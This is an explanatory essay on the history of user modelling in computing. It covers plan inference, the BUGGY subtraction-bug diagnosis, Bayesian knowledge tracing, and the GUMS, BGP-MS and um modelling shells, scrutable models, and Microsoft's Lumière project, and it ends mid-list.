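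The task was also easy because travellers had two possible goals and each conversation was short and stayed on one subject. The program would have treated a railway enthusiast who wanted to photograph the Montreal train as a passenger and given the gate, which would do no harm. In a wider subject, goals are harder to guess and mistakes matter more. Kass and Finin note that the usual solution was to store nearly every possible plan in advance, which requires "an omniscience on the part of the system designers", since they must foresee users' bad plans as well as the good ones.

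The hand-written rules also missed differences in meaning that English speakers recognize. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally is not, but the rules gave both the same interpretation. Perrault and Allen saw no obvious way to fix this without making the scores depend on the sentence's grammar, which they had tried to keep out of the reasoning about plans.

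Inferring a speaker's goal could also take a lot of searching. Reading "Can you reach the salt?" as a request takes seven inferences, and other rules could also apply at many of the steps. Perrault and Allen expected an efficient system to take short cuts through many such chains, but doubted that it could avoid searching when people put things in unusual ways. Lesh and Sidner (1998) later kept the search manageable in a program that worked alongside its user. The program used what the user was focusing on, worked with plans whose details were not yet filled in, and could ask the user for clarification when the user's plan was unclear. As a result, users had to tell the program less.

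Levesque's more basic objection, in *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, is that theories of this kind do not by themselves explain even simple conversations about a task. People who are doing something together constantly confirm and elaborate what they have said. Levesque argues that they do this because they share an intention to finish the task, which is more than each of them guessing at the other's plan.

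### Pollack's objection

Perrault and colleagues allowed for false beliefs. A traveller could be wrong about when a train left, and the clerk could say so. But the program had only one set of descriptions of what actions require and achieve, which it used for both its own reasoning and the traveller's. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, Pollack (1986) asked whose beliefs these descriptions were. If they were only the clerk's, nothing showed that the traveller reasoned in the same way, and if they were the traveller's, it was unclear how the clerk had learned them. The program assumed that both held them. This does little harm at a station, where nearly everyone knows how to board a train, but people often ask for help with computers because they are wrong about how something works.

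Pollack therefore defined a plan by what is in a person's mind. Someone has a plan if they believe they can do certain things, believe that doing them will achieve the goal, and intend to do them for that reason. A person who means to phone the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan even if Kathy went home yesterday. The system can then compare the beliefs behind the plan with its own and shape its answer accordingly. In her main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The reply depends on what the system finds wrong with the plan:

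| What is wrong | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Here is the command. |
| The system does not offer that setting | You can't do that, but you can move the file to a directory protected by a password, which will keep Tom out. |
| The setting exists but will not stop Tom | Here is the command, but Tom is the system manager, and permissions don't apply to him. |
| The setting does not exist and nothing will stop Tom | You can't do that, and there is no way to keep Tom out. |

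Under the old assumption, a program had no principled way to produce the third reply, because it could not represent a user who was wrong about what the command would achieve. Pollack also distinguished mistaken plans from questions that make no sense to the listener. If someone says he needs to learn to stand on his head so he can talk to Kathy, the listener cannot work out which false belief would connect the two, and "Huh?" is a fair reply.

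Pollack built these ideas into SPIRIT, a small demonstration system that answered questions about computer mail, so again the evidence that the method works comes from selected examples. She assumed that the system's own beliefs were complete and correct, which she thought reasonable for a program that answers questions. She recognized, however, that in more general conversation a system would sometimes have to revise its beliefs.

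A system can also be wrong about the user's plan. Kobsa and Wahlster observed in 1988 that nearly all such programs allowed for an incomplete picture of the plan but never for a mistaken one. By then, Sandra Carberry had outlined how a program might detect such a mistake and resolve it with the user. Konolige and Pollack's *Ascribing Plans to Agents* later treated every conclusion about someone's plan as provisional and provided a way to state reasons for preferring one explanation over another.

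### Present wants and lasting tastes

Allen's program needed no record of individual travellers, because its expectations were the same for everyone and the plan it inferred was useful only until the traveller had an answer. Kass and Finin thought that recognizing people's preferences was less important than inferring their goals and plans, and said this was why researchers had given preferences less attention.

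That ranking seems wrong for recommending novels. But the station program helps to identify a gap in a model of tastes. Suppose a reader whom Grundy correctly describes as fond of long philosophical novels comes back to find a present for a nine-year-old niece. The suggestions will be useless even if every entry in the synopsis is accurate, because Grundy's design assumed that people wanted books for themselves. More evidence about the reader's tastes would not help. The program would have to infer the purpose of the request and then judge whether those tastes were relevant. Today's assistants face the same problem when they apply a stored preference that conflicts with the user's current request.

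## BUGGY and knowledge tracing, two models of what a student knows

A tutoring program can usually take its user's goal for granted, since a pupil doing exercises is normally trying to get them right. It is harder to work out what the pupil already knows. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987) reviewed about twenty tutoring programs, which commonly used this information to decide when a pupil could move to a new topic, how hard to make the next problem, which ideas an explanation could rely on and when to interrupt with advice.

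The most common kind of student model was the overlay, a term Ira Goldstein introduced in 1977. The designer lists the facts or rules that an expert in the subject knows, and the model records which of them the student knows. VanLehn compares the overlay to a sheet of paper with holes in it, laid over the expert's knowledge so that only part of it shows. Some programs record partial mastery by storing a number for each item instead of a yes or no.

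West, a program that coached children in a board game, shows how a program can fill in an overlay. On each turn the child combined three random numbers into an arithmetic expression whose value set how far the child's token moved. If a child chose 5 × 2 − 1, West counted one use each of multiplication and subtraction. It also worked out the move an expert would have made and counted a miss for each skill that the expert's move used and the child's did not. If West had counted many misses and few uses of parentheses, the child probably did not understand them.

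The counts were rough. A child who overlooked the best move because of one unfamiliar skill got a miss for every skill that move used and the child's own move didn't, so West offered help only when misses were high compared with uses. Some children also didn't care about winning and wanted to bump their opponent as often as possible. Judged as if they were playing to win, they seemed to lack skills they may well have had. To allow for this, West could try other objectives from a list and keep the one that made the child's moves most consistent.

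An overlay can only represent gaps in a pupil's knowledge. Pupils also hold wrong ideas that are not part of the expert's knowledge, so a program with an overlay would record a child who has invented a faulty method of subtraction as not having learned the usual one. Pollack found a similar weakness in the station program, which could not represent a traveller with a different idea of what an action would achieve.

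### Subtraction errors as faulty procedures

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed BUGGY to represent wrong ideas about arithmetic. Their best-known article on it appeared in 1978, after a longer report with colleagues, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977). They wrote that, in their experience, children follow procedures very well but often follow the wrong ones, whereas teachers commonly assume that children who get sums wrong are following the right procedure erratically.

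Whenever a column added up to more than nine, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. His teacher had thought for much of the school year that his answers were random. On one word problem, he correctly saw that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but he answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

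BUGGY represented a skill as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in a column or borrowing from the next one. Most of these procedures had two or three faulty versions as well as the correct one. Brown and Burton called the faults bugs, after the errors in computer programs. To test an explanation of a child's mistakes, the program replaced a correct procedure with a faulty one, did the child's exercises and compared its answers with the child's.

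A common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Brown and colleagues use the problem 15300 − 9522, for which the correct answer is 5778. Working from the right, a child with this bug reasons as follows:

1. Units: 0 and 2 differ by 2.
2. Tens: 0 and 2 differ by 2.
3. Hundreds: 3 and 5 differ by 2.
4. Thousands: 5 and 9 differ by 4.
5. Ten thousands: there is nothing to subtract, so the 1 stays.

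This bug gives 14222 for the first problem and 744 for 712 − 56, where the correct answer is 656. On the first problem, a child who writes 0 whenever the top digit is too small gets 10000, and one who adds the borrowed ten but never reduces the next column gets 16888. An overlay model would record all three children as unable to borrow.

For Brown and Burton's group, saying that a child has a bug meant predicting which problems the child would get wrong, and the exact digits of the wrong answers, over an entire test (Brown and VanLehn, *Repair Theory*, 1980). They distinguished bugs from slips, which are careless errors such as writing 3 for 9 − 5. The diagnostic program looked for the explanation that needed the fewest slips.

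Even exact predictions can mislead if the test problems are badly chosen. Brown and colleagues also made BUGGY into a game in which teachers questioned a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5, then tried 18 + 6 and got 15. They decided that when a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the two digits of the total, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 3. That rule explains both answers, but it predicts 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. All three answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit in the problem. The team's first two examples were too similar to tell these explanations apart. A later version of the diagnostic program, IDEBUGGY, searched for problems on which each remaining explanation predicted a different answer.

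Bugs can also hide one another. Suppose a child believes that 0 minus anything is 0. In 712 − 56, the child borrows for the units, which turns the 1 in the tens column into 0, and the bug then gives 706. If the child also takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, there is no borrowing, so the 1 never becomes 0. The answer is 744, with no sign of the first bug. BUGGY therefore worked out in advance the answers for every pair of its 55 bugs, about 3,000 combinations. Burton found children with four bugs at once, and working out every set of four in advance would have meant about nine million combinations. BUGGY's successor, DEBUGGY, combined bugs only as needed, starting with those that explained some of the child's answers.

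### How many children the catalogue explained

The researchers built a library of 104 bugs for DEBUGGY by analysing several thousand tests by hand. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that 76 different bugs turned up in data from thousands of children. Brown and VanLehn wrote in 1980 that they could account for a substantial number of errors and were finding few new bugs.

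Subtraction programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children, according to Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992). (This is John Burton, not the Richard Burton who worked on BUGGY.) A different model, in Young and O'Shea's *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made in over 1,500 problems, excluding mistakes in number facts. The two figures are not comparable because the first counts children and the second counts errors.

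Young and O'Shea's result also weakens the contrast with overlays. They produced most of the wrong strategies by leaving single rules out of a correct procedure or adding rules that belonged to other kinds of arithmetic. An overlay with small enough rules could represent the omissions but not the additions.

So many children escaped diagnosis partly because their bugs were not stable. VanLehn describes a third-grade pupil who solved four problems correctly, then met two that required borrowing from a zero and got them wrong in two different ways. Brown and VanLehn propose that a child who reaches a step he cannot carry out will improvise to get past it, and may improvise differently the next time even though the gap in his knowledge is the same.

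Their theory also traces some bugs to teaching. Six of the 375 children with bugs in one sample always borrowed from the leftmost column, so they got 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. All the textbooks those children used introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost, so the examples left unclear whether to borrow from the next column or the leftmost one.

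### Knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson returned to the overlay but treated each entry in it as uncertain. Their *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) describes a tutoring program that helped students write short computer programs. It used several hundred programming rules to solve each exercise step by step along with the student. When a step required a rule, the tutor updated its estimate of the probability that the student had learned it.

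This kind of tutor faces a problem that VanLehn had pointed out. A student who guesses the right step will get credit for a rule he does not know. The opposite mistake also happens, because students who know a rule sometimes slip. Knowledge tracing allows for both. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and that the tutor can see only the answers. Each skill has four parameters, which designers usually estimate from the answers of earlier students:

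- initial knowledge, the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise;
- learning (T), the probability that a student who does not know the skill will learn it at each opportunity to use it;
- guess (G), the probability that a student who does not know it will answer correctly anyway;
- slip (S), the probability that a student who knows it will answer incorrectly.

Let p be the current probability that the student knows the skill. The first equation revises p in the light of an answer, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It has one form for correct answers and another for wrong ones:

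after a correct answer: p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

after a wrong answer: p′ = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

The top line of each fraction is the probability that the student knows the skill and gives that answer. The bottom line is the probability of that answer from any student, with or without the skill. The second equation allows for the chance that the student learned the skill during the exercise:

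new p = p′ + (1 − p′)T

Suppose that initial knowledge is 0.4, learning 0.2, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1, and that a student answers correctly, then wrongly, then correctly. After the first answer, p′ is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Adding a fifth of the remaining 0.25 gives 0.80. The whole sequence is:

| Answer | p before | After the answer | After the chance to learn |
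|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Correct | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The tutor set exercises on a rule until its probability reached 0.95, which it counted as mastery. This student therefore needs more practice, but a correct second answer would have raised the probability to 0.96. The result depends a good deal on the parameters. With a slip rate of three in ten instead of one in ten, the wrong answer would lower the estimate only to 0.68.

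Badly estimated parameters can make knowledge tracing fail. If they imply that students without a skill are more likely to answer correctly than students who have it, each correct answer lowers the estimate that the student has the skill. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* derives the range of parameters in which the model behaves as it should.

Grundy's confidence values also rose and fell with the evidence, but Rich had no way of checking whether 700 was the right number. A knowledge-tracing estimate can be turned into a forecast of whether a student will answer the next question correctly. With p at 0.84, the student above has a probability of 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.79, of doing so. Corbett and Anderson could therefore compare the model's forecasts with how students did on tests without the tutor. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) reports that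 the model predicted test performance quite well after changes prompted by earlier studies. It still tended to overestimate students' results slightly, possibly because some had learned to get through the tutor's exercises by methods that did not carry over to the test.

The model assumes that people learn each skill all at once, but good forecasts do not show that they do. The theory behind the tutors contradicts this assumption. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues hold that knowledge gains strength with practice and that weak knowledge leads to slips, so a student's slip rate should fall over time, whereas the model keeps it fixed. The basic model also leaves out forgetting and treats each skill separately. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey, explains that both simplifications matter because skills decay at different rates and a question that directly tests one skill may also depend on prerequisite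 skills.

Knowledge tracing also discards everything about an answer except whether it was right. It would treat 14222, 10000 and 16888 as the same evidence.

### How much diagnosis a tutor needs

A tutor may not need to tell those three answers apart. VanLehn argued in 1987 that diagnosis should be no more detailed than the teaching that follows it. He wrote that a tutor does not need a perfect model of a child's subtraction bug if its only remedy is to teach the procedure again.

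John Self, the early writer on student models, went further in 1990, arguing in *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* that no feasible amount of computation and observation could produce a complete and correct model of a student. The tutor would have to infer, from a small number of answers, every relevant belief the student holds, right or wrong, and how the student reasons with those beliefs. BUGGY's nine million combinations give some idea of the difficulty, and they cover only whole-number subtraction, one of the smallest subjects in the school curriculum.

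Self concluded that designers should stop trying to build such models, but he did not reject student modelling altogether. He advised them not to diagnose what they could not treat, and to let students say what they think instead of guessing at it. Sparck Jones had given similar advice about user models in general the year before, and critics later complained that general-purpose systems held more information than any program used.

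Experiments gave the argument some support. Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, compared teaching that addressed each pupil's specific errors with reteaching the procedure. Both helped, but addressing specific errors worked no better than reteaching. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Error patterns*, similarly argued that finding a pattern in a child's errors does little to tell a teacher how to help.

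Brown and VanLehn's theory suggests why. If a child improvises because he has never learned to borrow from a zero, the bug may be gone by the next problem. Explaining why it is wrong would correct only that improvisation, whereas teaching him to borrow from a zero would deal with all of them.

There are two good replies to the sceptics. Sleeman's comparison tested only what the tutors did with a diagnosis, and better explanations of errors might have had more effect. Reteaching also requires some diagnosis, because the teacher must know what to reteach. The boy who wrote down the wrong digit would have gained little from extra lessons on word problems. He needed a diagnosis detailed enough to identify his trouble with carrying in addition, but perhaps no more detailed than that.

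Detailed diagnosis can also help people other than the pupil being taught. If VanLehn is right about borrowing from the leftmost column, a textbook publisher could prevent the error by including some three-column problems. Researchers learned this from a catalogue of hundreds of children's bugs, and could not have learned it from a model of any one student.

A model can also be useful without being complete, as *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model* (2010) argues in answer to Self. That project followed another part of his advice by giving an existing tutor a model that students could discuss and dispute, so that the program did not have to rely on inference alone.

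Knowledge tracing fits Self's advice better than BUGGY does, because its estimate for each skill supports a decision the tutor can make, whether to set another exercise or move on. This probably helps explain why it has lasted. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, describes it as still the most widely used method of its kind at scale and says its results are easy to interpret.

Since 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks to predict students' answers. With enough data, these networks usually predict better than the basic four-parameter model, but much of their lead disappears when the simpler model accounts for more differences between students and questions. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* extends the simpler model this way by adding item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each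 student's ability and each question's difficulty. The neural networks' estimates are also harder for teachers to interpret.

Language models can do part of what BUGGY did without a library of bugs, because they can read a pupil's working and describe the mistake in words. By 2026 this had made detailed diagnosis far less laborious than when researchers had to go through thousands of tests by hand. Sleeman's difficulty remains, since a correct description of the mistake helps the pupil only if it leads to better teaching than going over the method again. Describing one mistake also does not replace knowledge tracing, which combines evidence from many answers into an estimate that later answers can prove wrong.

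## GUMS, BGP-MS and um, general-purpose user modelling systems

The designers of Grundy, the station program and the early tutors built each user model for one program only. Many other adaptive systems appeared in the decade after Rich's thesis, and according to Kobsa it was often unclear which parts of them modelled the user. Brajnik, Tasso and Vaccher call building such models ad hoc and demanding, and a team starting a new system could reuse almost nothing from earlier ones.

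Developers of expert systems, which reason with rules taken from specialists, had already dealt with a similar problem. MYCIN combined medical rules with a general mechanism for reasoning from them. Its developers removed the medical rules and kept the mechanism, calling it EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Others could build a new expert system by adding rules about a different subject. Commercial products of this kind, known as shells, became very popular.

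A user modelling shell applies the same idea to information about people. It provides ways to store assumptions about a user, draw conclusions from them, detect conflicts and answer questions, and the developer adds the parts specific to the application, such as its stereotypes. *A General User Modelling Facility* (1988) gave another reason for the separation, that a variety of applications could use the same facility.

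### GUMS and contradictions

Tim Finin and David Drager wrote the first of these systems after Finin's group had worked on several programs that needed user models, including the help program WIZARD. *GUMS 1* (Finin and Drager, 1986) describes a strict division of labour between GUMS and the application. The application interacts with the user and sends GUMS information about them. GUMS stores this information, infers more from it and answers the application's queries about the user.

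Like Grundy, GUMS started from stereotypes, but it marked each fact in a stereotype as definite or default instead of giving it a numerical confidence value. In Finin and Drager's example, a programmer certainly knows what a file is and probably knows what a file directory is. The application could therefore get four answers to a question about a user: true, false, assumed true and assumed false. GUMS looked for a definite answer first and used a default only if it found none.

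When the application reported something new, GUMS checked it by trying to derive the opposite from what it already held. What happened next depended on the kind of fact that the report contradicted:

- If a user classed as a programmer turned out not to know what a file directory was, the report overrode the default and the user was still a programmer. GUMS did not even need to delete the default, because it would always find the definite answer first.
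- If the user did not know what a file was, the stereotype itself had to be wrong. GUMS told the application about the conflict and moved the user up the hierarchy to the nearest more general stereotype that did not contain the contradicted fact.

When new information contradicted a user's stereotype, GUMS could only move the user up the hierarchy to a more general one. Finin and Drager's hierarchy included experts on two makes of Lisp machine (computers built for the programming language Lisp), Symbolics and Xerox. If a user classed as a Symbolics expert failed to recognize one of its basic commands, GUMS would treat them as an expert on Lisp machines in general, without considering whether Xerox fitted better. Each user could also have only one stereotype at a time, whereas Grundy combined several. Finin and Drager wanted to describe someone as an expert on one system and a novice on another,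 but the prototype could not do this.

GUMS also missed some conclusions that follow from a new fact. Finin and Drager give the rule that people know about redirection, a way of sending a program's output somewhere else, if and only if they know about both files and pipes. The default is that they know about neither. If the application reports that a user knows about redirection, she must also know about files and pipes, but GUMS still answered "assumed false" for both, because it used the rule only to infer knowledge of redirection from knowledge of files and pipes.

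GUMS took a short cut by working out every answer from scratch and never storing its conclusions, so it never had to withdraw one. A system that does store its conclusions has to keep track of which assumptions they depend on. If it assumes that a user is a student, infers that she is short of money, and then learns that she is a professor, it should drop the assumption, and also the inference unless something else supports it.

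UMT, a shell by Giorgio Brajnik and Carlo Tasso, recorded which assumptions each conclusion depended on. Kobsa (1993) writes in *User Modeling* that UMT found every consistent combination of assumptions and chose one using preference rules. For example, its rules favored assumptions reported by the application over those supplied by a stereotype. If the application later rejected a conclusion, UMT could trace the assumptions behind it and choose another combination.

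### BGP-MS and assumptions in logic

Kobsa's own shell, BGP-MS, was designed for conversational systems, which may need to represent more than a list of what the user knows. It kept the user's beliefs, goals and abilities in separate partitions. It could also represent whether a belief was private or shared, and what the user believed about the system, including what they thought its goals were. A help program that keeps its own beliefs separate from the user's can represent a user who is wrong about what a command will do, as Pollack's mail file example required.

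Developers could state these assumptions in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, with added operators that mark a statement as something the user believes or wants. This language can express things that Prolog, the programming language behind GUMS, cannot state directly, such as that a user knows one of two text editors, without specifying which. BGP-MS could pass such statements to a theorem-proving program to draw further conclusions. This reasoning can be very slow, so BGP-MS translated the statements into simpler forms where possible.

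BGP-MS also came with built-in rules for drawing inferences from conversation. Suppose a customer asks a program for a refund, and the program refuses and reports this to BGP-MS. BGP-MS then records that both sides know that the customer wants the refund and that the system does not want to give it. The same rule applies to any subject and any means of communication, so the program's designer doesn't have to write it.

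### um and its lists of evidence

Judy Kay of the University of Sydney took a simpler approach in um, which could keep contradictory evidence in the model indefinitely, whereas GUMS and UMT were built to settle contradictions. For each attribute of a user, um kept separate lists of evidence that it was true and evidence that it was false. Every item of evidence had a source, a time and one of five types: an observation, the activation of a stereotype, the result of a rule, something the user had entered, or something the system had told the user. The last type matters for teaching, because a person who has been told about a command may now know it.

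The lists held evidence about whether the attribute was true, but no conclusion. A program that needed one read the evidence and decided by its own method.

Suppose a film adviser built on um has the following evidence about whether a user likes documentaries. The example is invented, but it has the form um used.

| Date | Source | Type | Likes documentaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Sign-up form | User input | For |
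| 2 March | "Teacher" stereotype | Stereotype | For |
| 9 April | Film player: stopped after ten minutes | Observation | Against |
| 16 April | Film player: stopped after ten minutes | Observation | Against |
| 23 April | Film player: stopped after ten minutes | Observation | Against |

A program that always accepts the user's latest statement will conclude that she likes documentaries. One that goes by the most recent evidence of any kind will conclude that she does not. A third might give four points to a statement by the user and one point to any other evidence. It would conclude that she likes documentaries, by five points to three, but three more abandoned documentaries would make the score five to six and reverse that conclusion.

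Suppose the user looks at the list and sees that the recommendations have changed because she watches documentaries late in the evening and falls asleep. She enters again that she likes documentaries, which adds four points and makes the score nine to six. The six observations remain and would still be useful to a program choosing something for eleven o'clock at night.

If the system had stored only a conclusion, it would have had to choose between the statement and the behaviour when they conflicted, and later programs would have had to accept that choice. Keeping the evidence also helps with the problem illustrated by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pantry. A program that predicts what someone will eat can rely on observations, while one that orders the shopping can give priority to what the owner says she wants. However, the designer still has to decide how much weight each kind of evidence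 deserves, and the points in the example are arbitrary. Two programs can also reach opposite conclusions about the same person, since um left the interpretation to each of them.

*The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes two uses of um, a film adviser and a set of coaches that taught people more about their text editor. Unlike GUMS, then, um supported working programs.

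### Models that people can inspect

Kay regarded a user model as belonging to the person it described. Users of um could read and change their models, and she accepted that some might, in Kobsa's word, "sabotage" them. She called a model "scrutable" if its subject can inspect, understand and correct it. According to the *Full Publication List* on her website, the term dates from her 1998 thesis, and she preferred it to "transparent" because it reflects the effort that people have to make.

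Evidence lists suit this purpose because they already contain the explanation. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, a reader who wonders why her personalized newspaper picked a story about the film *Flipper*. The system can show her that she gave high ratings to several *Flipper* films and other children's films about animals, and that she ordered some from an online service. If the system stored only a number for her interest in such films, she could not see the reason for it. Kay also pointed to the 1995 European data protection directive, which required that people be able to get their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

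In *Learner Control*, Kay gives several more reasons for letting people see their own user models. Users can spot mistakes, which answers the complaint that adaptive systems infer too much from too little evidence. Programmers are likely to take more care if they know that users will see the results. Pupils who can see a tutoring system's model of their knowledge may also reflect on their learning and plan it better.

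Users who have access to a large model also need an overview, the details and explanations of its terms. A pupil who finds an entry for "minuend" in a model of her arithmetic cannot judge it unless she knows that the minuend is the number from which another is subtracted. Kobsa doubted that giving users access would work for large models at all, because he expected many of them to contain an enormous number of trivial assumptions that would be hard to put into ordinary English. This objection applies more strongly to BGP-MS, which uses logical formulas about beliefs, than to um.

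A user who understands the system's model of her may still not know what the system does with it. Kobsa mentions HAM-ANS, an experimental hotel-booking program with a mode that deliberately misled customers to influence their choice of room. A guest could have confirmed that every entry about her preferences was correct without learning this. Kobsa therefore recommended warning people that a system might serve someone else's interests.

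### Do people look?

The little evidence about whether people use these facilities is mixed. Marek Czarkowski and Kay built Tutor, a web-based teaching system that added or removed passages according to the student's answers to a few questions, such as whether they were learning the material or revising it. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for a field trial and that 29 per cent of them (about 33) explored how the system adapted to them. Of those, 27 per cent (about 9) checked what it had included and left out. The developers considered the trial quite successful, although most of the students never explored the adaptation.

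The trial also showed that some students did not realize they could change their answers later. A second version of Tutor failed a usability test of its explanations, so its developers redesigned them. In the third version, each adapted page had a link labelled "How was this page adapted to you?", which led to a copy of the page with the added passages in green and the omitted ones in red.

Five people tried this version while thinking aloud. They all played an invented student, Fred, and followed a worksheet in which they had to find out how the page had changed for him. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, and a browser fault opened the explanation for another, so only one found it unaided. The screen displayed a message that they could change Fred's answers at any time, but three were unsure or mistaken about this after filling in the form. Four eventually changed the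 answers, and the fifth could not find the page.

Most participants understood the explanation once they reached it, so the main difficulty was finding it. Five people are too few to show how common this problem is, and the worksheet prompted them to look for an explanation they might otherwise never have looked for. Tutor was also an easy case because its model contained only the user's own answers, so there were no doubtful inferences to understand or correct. The later memory pages of AI assistants, which users can also edit, contain material the system chose.

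It is also uncertain whether looking at their user model helps people. Kay reports that the user model in the text-editor coaches was associated with users learning more, but this may be because people who take an interest in their model are keener to learn.

### Why the shells spread so little

In his 2001 review, Kobsa concluded that the academic shells had not spread much, even among researchers. Nobody had used GUMS with an application, although later systems followed its basic plan. BGP-MS seemed to be the only shell used outside the institution where it began, and even it had few reports of extensive use. Kobsa had designed BGP-MS himself, so he had no obvious motive to play down its success.

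His account of how developers designed the shells suggests one reason, although he does not draw the connection himself. They mostly chose the features by intuition or from experience with their own earlier systems. Nobody had surveyed existing adaptive programs to find out which features those programs needed. Two researchers looked for evidence, but they only picked out programs in the literature that would have benefited from the shell they had built.

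Most developers of these shells came from artificial intelligence, dialogue research or computer-based teaching, where systems needed complicated reasoning about beliefs. They therefore wanted their shells to work in any subject, express every type of assumption and perform every type of inference. In the mid-1990s the field moved to adaptive websites and simpler learning environments, which had little use for such reasoning.

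The comparison with expert systems was probably also misleading. Once a developer had supplied the rules, EMYCIN performed the new program's main task. With few exceptions, user modelling shells left a hard problem to the application, which had to interpret the user's actions before there was anything to store. A designer who had already solved that problem might well have found it easier to keep the results in a few variables than to learn a new system.

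In 1989, when most researchers assumed that a richer user model was always better, Sparck Jones had argued against the ambition behind the shells. She advised concentrating on the properties a decision depends on, partly because the others are hard to judge. For example, a decision about social security benefits depends on the applicant's age and disability but not on her honesty, although a program that could judge her honesty might ask better questions.

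To show how hard such a judgement is, she wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a clerk enters the details of an 89-year-old widow. The widow reports her pension to the penny, mentions that a priest occasionally gives her two pounds and says that her daughter sometimes visits. These details suggest that the widow is honest, but each is weak evidence. Giving the exact pence, for instance, may only show that she likes to be accurate. The program could ask more questions, but it has countless other properties to choose from and little basis for judging which are worth investigating.

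Sparck Jones thought that a system should sometimes not try to find out a user's properties, even those that affect its decision. In another of her examples, a customer asks a travel program whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the program guesses his reason, its reply may seem odd, and if it asks, he may find the question irritating. It can instead list the trains with their times, types and prices, and the customer can choose according to his own reasons.

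She still wanted designers to make every effort to model the properties that a decision requires, and she thought that tutoring programs succeeded because they kept to a narrow set. Her argument is weaker for systems that model a person for years, because she considered only single sessions and assumed that longer-term modelling was not essentially different. Evidence that is too weak to act on after one session may become useful after fifty, and um could store it without drawing a conclusion in the meantime. But more evidence of the same kind will not always help, since a widow who likes to be accurate will give the exact pence every time.

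### Commercial servers

The companies that began selling personalization software in the late 1990s had different requirements. Most of their products were servers, which run separately from the applications and can supply several of them at once. Jon Orwant's Doppelgänger, an academic system, had worked in a similar way. A server lets applications share information about users, and a company can add data it already holds, such as purchase records. The server also has to keep working when thousands of customers arrive at once. The academic shells did badly on this and on most of the companies' other requirements.

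Logical inference was of little use to online shops because, as Kobsa explains, people's choices of music, clothes or restaurants depend on vaguer things such as taste and lifestyle, and are hard to reconstruct as a series of reasoning steps. Companies found collaborative filtering more useful, and the commercial version of GroupLens applied it to what customers had rated, looked at, put in the shopping basket or bought. Shops also wanted to adapt to first-time visitors during a short visit, which left no time to build a detailed picture of their beliefs and goals.

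Most of these systems stored no assumptions about the customer, which had drawbacks. If a customer buys three books about pregnancy, a server that compares purchases can recommend a fourth, probably a good one, without recording that she is pregnant, so other applications have no such fact to use. If the books were for her sister, she also has no assumption to correct. She could only remove the purchases themselves, although the record of them is accurate.

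## Lumière and the Microsoft Office Assistant

A shopper can easily scroll past a bad book recommendation, but unrequested advice from a help program can interrupt someone's work. The program therefore has to judge both what the user needs and whether the help is worth the interruption. Microsoft Research began studying both problems in 1993 in a project called Lumière. Some of the results went into the Office Assistant, the animated character that Microsoft shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. The default character was a paper clip, soon widely known as Clippy. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as often hated during its years in the product.

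### Experts in another room

The Lumière team first tested whether human experts could work out what help users needed by watching them. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer. People with varying skill worked through tasks in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. They believed that an experimental help system was following their work and would sometimes guess how to help. In fact, an expert in another room, who did not know what tasks they had been given, was watching a copy of the screen and typing advice that appeared on a second monitor.

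This was keyhole recognition, which the designers of the train-station program had avoided because their travellers said what they wanted. The experts managed it, but they were usually unsure of the user's goal and of whether a particular piece of advice would help, and they were sometimes confused for a while before they understood what was going on.

Bad advice distracted users and reinforced the expert's mistakes. Users knew that the system was experimental, yet they generally read its messages carefully and often took them seriously. Even when the expert had misunderstood what they wanted, many began trying out the features the advice described. The expert then concluded that the guess had been right and sent more advice along the same lines. For example, a user who wanted to sort a column might receive a tip about charts and open the chart menu to see what it meant, which the expert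 would take as a sign of interest in charts.

The researchers do not say how often this happened, but they directly observed that a system's guesses can produce the behaviour that seems to confirm them, a problem Rich and her critics had raised only as a possibility. With practice, the experts learned to give less advice, break it into small steps and make it conditional, starting with "if you are trying to do x".

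### Clues that fade

By watching the experts, the team also learned which clues were useful. They sorted them into six classes:

- searching, such as opening one menu after another;
- attention, such as selecting a chart or lingering over part of a document;
- introspection, meaning a sudden pause or a marked slowing down;
- undesired effects, such as undoing a command or closing a dialog box without using it;
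- inefficient sequences, where the user takes a long route although a shortcut exists;
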